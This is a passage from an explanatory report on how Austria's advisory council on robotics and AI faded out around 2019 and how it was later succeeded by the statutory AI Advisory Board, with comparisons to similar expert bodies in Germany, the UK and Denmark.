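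Members of parliament later criticised the slow delivery. The government produced an implementation plan in 2024, three years after the strategy. That October, two advisory bodies called for a complete revision. The Court of Audit, which examines public spending, published its own report in 2025.

The government had accepted the council's advice to revise the strategy in small steps, but three years later its advisers thought it needed to start again. The call for a revision suggests that the regular updates were not working as planned. It does not prove that the original strategy was bad, because any text from 2021 would have needed substantial changes after AI chatbots spread.

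## How did the council end in 2019, and how did similar bodies fare?

The council's known work stopped in 2019, the year Austria's governing coalition collapsed. Who ended the council, when and why is undocumented, and it may never have been formally dissolved. The ministry does not seem to have announced a dissolution, and neither the members nor opposition politicians seem to have commented publicly on one.

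### The date

The council's last known activity was meeting with ministry officials about the strategy in the months up to June 2019. Köszegi's *CV* (2025) lists only one publication by the council among its policy documents, the white paper.

However, Köszegi dates her time as chair from 2017 to 2021, and Coeckelbergh gives the same years for his membership. This is probably not a mistake, since Köszegi's dates for the High-Level Expert Group in Brussels, 2018 to 2020, are correct. The members' appointments may have formally continued until 2021, or the two may have counted the council as existing until the government published its AI strategy that year. The year 2019 is therefore a reasonable date for the end of the council's work, but the council may have formally existed for longer.

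Someone was also still maintaining the council's website in 2020. Köszegi's link to the white paper leads to a folder labelled March 2020, probably the month someone uploaded the file. This is weak evidence that the members were still meeting, because a secretary or web designer could have uploaded it.

Other organisations' pages don't establish when the council ended. TU Wien's staff profile of Sabine Theresia Köszegi describes her chairmanship in the past tense but gives no end date. The OECD's *AI in Austria* page still listed the council among the country's AI policies in March 2025, long after it had, by any account, stopped work.

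Such an unclear ending was possible because the mandate set no term and cited no law. A minister could have ended the council's work by not asking the members for anything further.

### The fall of the coalition

On 17 May 2019 two German news outlets published a secretly recorded video in which Heinz-Christian Strache, the vice-chancellor and leader of the Freedom Party, appeared to offer public contracts in return for help with an election campaign. The coalition broke up within days. Hofer left the transport ministry on 22 May, and its secretary general, Andreas Reichhardt, became minister. Parliament voted out the rest of the government on 27 May, but Reichhardt kept his post in the caretaker cabinet that took office in June. After the election of 29 September, the People's Party formed a coalition with the Greens in January 2020, and Gewessler took over the ministry.

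*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), a report by the Austrian Court of Audit (Rechnungshof Österreich), lists the two changes of government among the causes of the strategy's delay. Hofer and Schramböck had announced the strategy for the 2019 technology talks at the Alpbach forum, according to APA-Science's news report *"Menschzentrierte" KI-Strategie ohne Finanzierungspfad*. Köszegi's appearance at Alpbach in August 2019, on a panel about responsibility in AI, does not show that the council was still active, because she was also a member of the expert group in Brussels.

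The council ended around the time the coalition collapsed, but a change of minister does not by itself explain its end, since the council had already survived one in 2017. Reichhardt had also held a senior post in the ministry during most of the council's work, so he was not a newcomer. There is no good evidence that he, Hofer or Gewessler closed the council or objected to its advice.

Later governments did not disown the council either. A 2021 cabinet paper on the finished strategy, published by the Bundeskanzleramt (the Federal Chancellery), described the council's creation in 2017 as part of the process that led to the strategy. The mention was friendly but reveals little about how the relationship ended.

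### The years without an AI council

For more than four years, the government had no standing council of outside experts devoted to AI. The research council still advised on research policy. According to Rechnungshof Österreich, the climate ministry (formerly the transport ministry) also paid five contractors about €313,000 between 2021 and 2023 for support with the strategy, including legal advice and a website.

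These contractors were not a substitute for the council, because a consultant who edits a strategy follows the ministry's instructions, while the council could give unrequested advice. But the payments show that the ministry was willing to spend money on outside help with the strategy after the council had stopped work.

At the end of 2021 the government set up the AI Policy Forum, the working group planned in the strategy. It was open to officials from all the ministries, including those the robotics council had not reported to. But it was less suited to independent criticism, because its members were monitoring their own ministries' measures.

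### The AI Advisory Board

On 12 December 2023 the government presented a new expert panel, the AI Advisory Board (KI-Beirat), together with plans for an AI service centre. Florian Tursky, the state secretary for digitalisation, was in charge of the project. Köszegi, who had served on the old council, was among the board's first members.

The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Walter Peissl member of Austria's first Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board* (2023) described the new board as the federal government's first. Austria had an earlier expert council on AI in ACRAI, but the description is defensible because ACRAI formally advised one ministry rather than the government as a whole.

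Unlike the robotics council, the board has a basis in statute. Parliament added it to the KommAustria Act, the law on Austria's media and communications authority, in early 2024. The Rechnungshof Österreich report describes how it works:

- **Members:** the board has eleven. The chancellor nominates three and the finance minister eight, and they should have special knowledge of ethics, research, economics, law or technology.
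- **Advice:** it informs and advises the federal government and RTR, the company that supports the regulation of broadcasting and telecommunications.
- **Other tasks:** it follows technological developments and contributes to the national AI strategy.

The board first met in February 2024, and its rules of procedure were still a draft in June.

The government had begun choosing members before the law was in place. Tursky had appointed Peissl, an expert on privacy and technology assessment, by mid-December. Kofler (2024), a Freedom Party politician, spoke on 15 February 2024, almost certainly in the upper house's debate on the board's law. He asked why the government was rushing through a law and a new body without the usual review of the draft and without seeking broad agreement, and said Austria already had enough competent institutions.

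Kofler had a point about the procedure. A review would have let outsiders suggest changes, such as requiring the government to answer the board's recommendations. His point about existing institutions is weaker. Austria had plenty of experts, but since 2019 the government had had no regular way to get independent advice on AI from a group of them.

The new arrangements also divided up work that the robotics council had combined. The board gives expert advice, while the service centre, which RTR runs, informs citizens and companies. The AI Policy Forum brings the ministries together. The AI Stakeholder Forum, for associations and interest groups, first met in March 2024 with participants from 23 organisations. Labour and industry had seats on the robotics council, but the board's members are not required to have experience representing either.

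This division lets each body concentrate on one task, but it makes coordination harder. Rechnungshof Österreich criticised the lack of a clear lead ministry and warned of duplicated work. It recommended that the Chancellery coordinate AI policy more strongly and, together with the ministry responsible for innovation, regularly review the bodies' tasks and membership. The Chancellery replied that it was already doing such reviews and that the ministries coordinated intensively through the AI Policy Forum.

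Within eight months of its first meeting, the board called for a complete revision of the strategy, jointly with FORWIT, the research council's successor. Their recommendation, FORWIT's *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024), also stated that Austria and Europe played little part in developing AI and that schools, universities, companies and public offices needed to build their skills. The two bodies published it on 7 October 2024, eight days after a parliamentary election, and addressed it to the next government. The timing was good because parties negotiating a coalition can still add to their programme.

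The board has survived some changes that might have ended a less formal body. In May 2024 the government moved the department for digitalisation from the finance ministry to the Chancellery, and a new coalition took office in March 2025. Köszegi still listed herself as a member in May 2025. The board's status in 2026 is less clear. Abolishing it would require a change in the law, but ministers may still take no interest in its advice.

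### Other advisory bodies

The table compares the Austrian bodies with two well-known foreign ones.

| Body | Appointed by | Basis and term | Main output | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics council (Austria) | Transport ministry | Ministry mandate, no term | White paper, 2018 | Last known work in 2019 |
| Data Ethics Commission (Germany) | Federal government | Cabinet decision, about one year | Report with 75 recommendations, 2019 | Finished with its report |
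| AI Council (United Kingdom) | Ministers | No statute | *AI Roadmap*, 2021 | Government closed it in 2023 |
| Research council, then FORWIT (Austria) | Federal ministers | Statute, fixed terms for members | Regular advice on research policy | FORWIT replaced the research council in 2023 |
| AI Advisory Board (Austria) | Chancellor and finance minister | Statute | Joint recommendation with FORWIT, 2024 | Köszegi still a member in May 2025 |

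The German commission is the clearest example of a fixed term. In 2018 the government gave the commission's 16 members a list of questions and about a year to answer them. They delivered their report on 23 October 2019. It was much more specific than the Austrian white paper. For example, it sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by how much harm they could do, from systems that needed no special rules to systems the state should ban. The Austrian council asked for special care with sensitive applications but did not work out a comparable scale.

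The commission had a fixed term and worked for a little over a year, while the robotics council was active for at least a year and a half. Because everyone knew when the commission's work would finish, its members could plan a complete report and nobody had to decide whether to continue. However, the commission no longer existed when the government had to act on its recommendations. The robotics council had the same problem, without the benefit of a planned ending.

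The British AI Council shows that a body without a statute can be useful and fairly durable. Its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 urged the government to adopt a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. The council also continued under several prime ministers, but they all came from the same party. Denmark's Data Ethics Council is a better test of whether a new advisory body could survive a change of government. A centre-right government set it up in the first half of 2019, and it continued after the Social Democrats took power that June.

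A statute does not guarantee survival either, since Austria's research council (RFTE) had one and still came to an end. It ended differently, however. Parliament passed a law creating FORWIT as its successor, and the RFTE's archived website gives the closing date and directs visitors to the new body. One notice on the site gives the year as 2021, but the others give 30 June 2023, and the council's last activity report covers the months up to that day.

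Fixed terms for members probably helped the research council as well. When their terms ended in 2020, the government had to appoint new members if it wanted the council to continue, and it did. The robotics council had no such deadline, so ministers could indefinitely put off deciding whether to continue it.

No published rule seems to have obliged a government to reply to any of these bodies. Requiring a reply within, say, six months would be a modest reform, because ministers could still reject the advice but would have to give reasons. Such a rule might also have produced a record of what the Austrian ministry thought of the white paper. However, a government could comply by sending a polite but uninformative letter, and none of the cases shows how well the rule would work.

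The comparison cannot show whether a statute or a fixed term would have saved the robotics council, because there are only a handful of cases, from countries with different political systems, and the bodies had different tasks. Governments may also give statutes to the councils they already value most, in which case political support, not the statute, would explain why those councils last longer. A more modest argument for a statute is that parliament has to vote to abolish the body, which leaves a public record and gives opposition members a chance to ask why.
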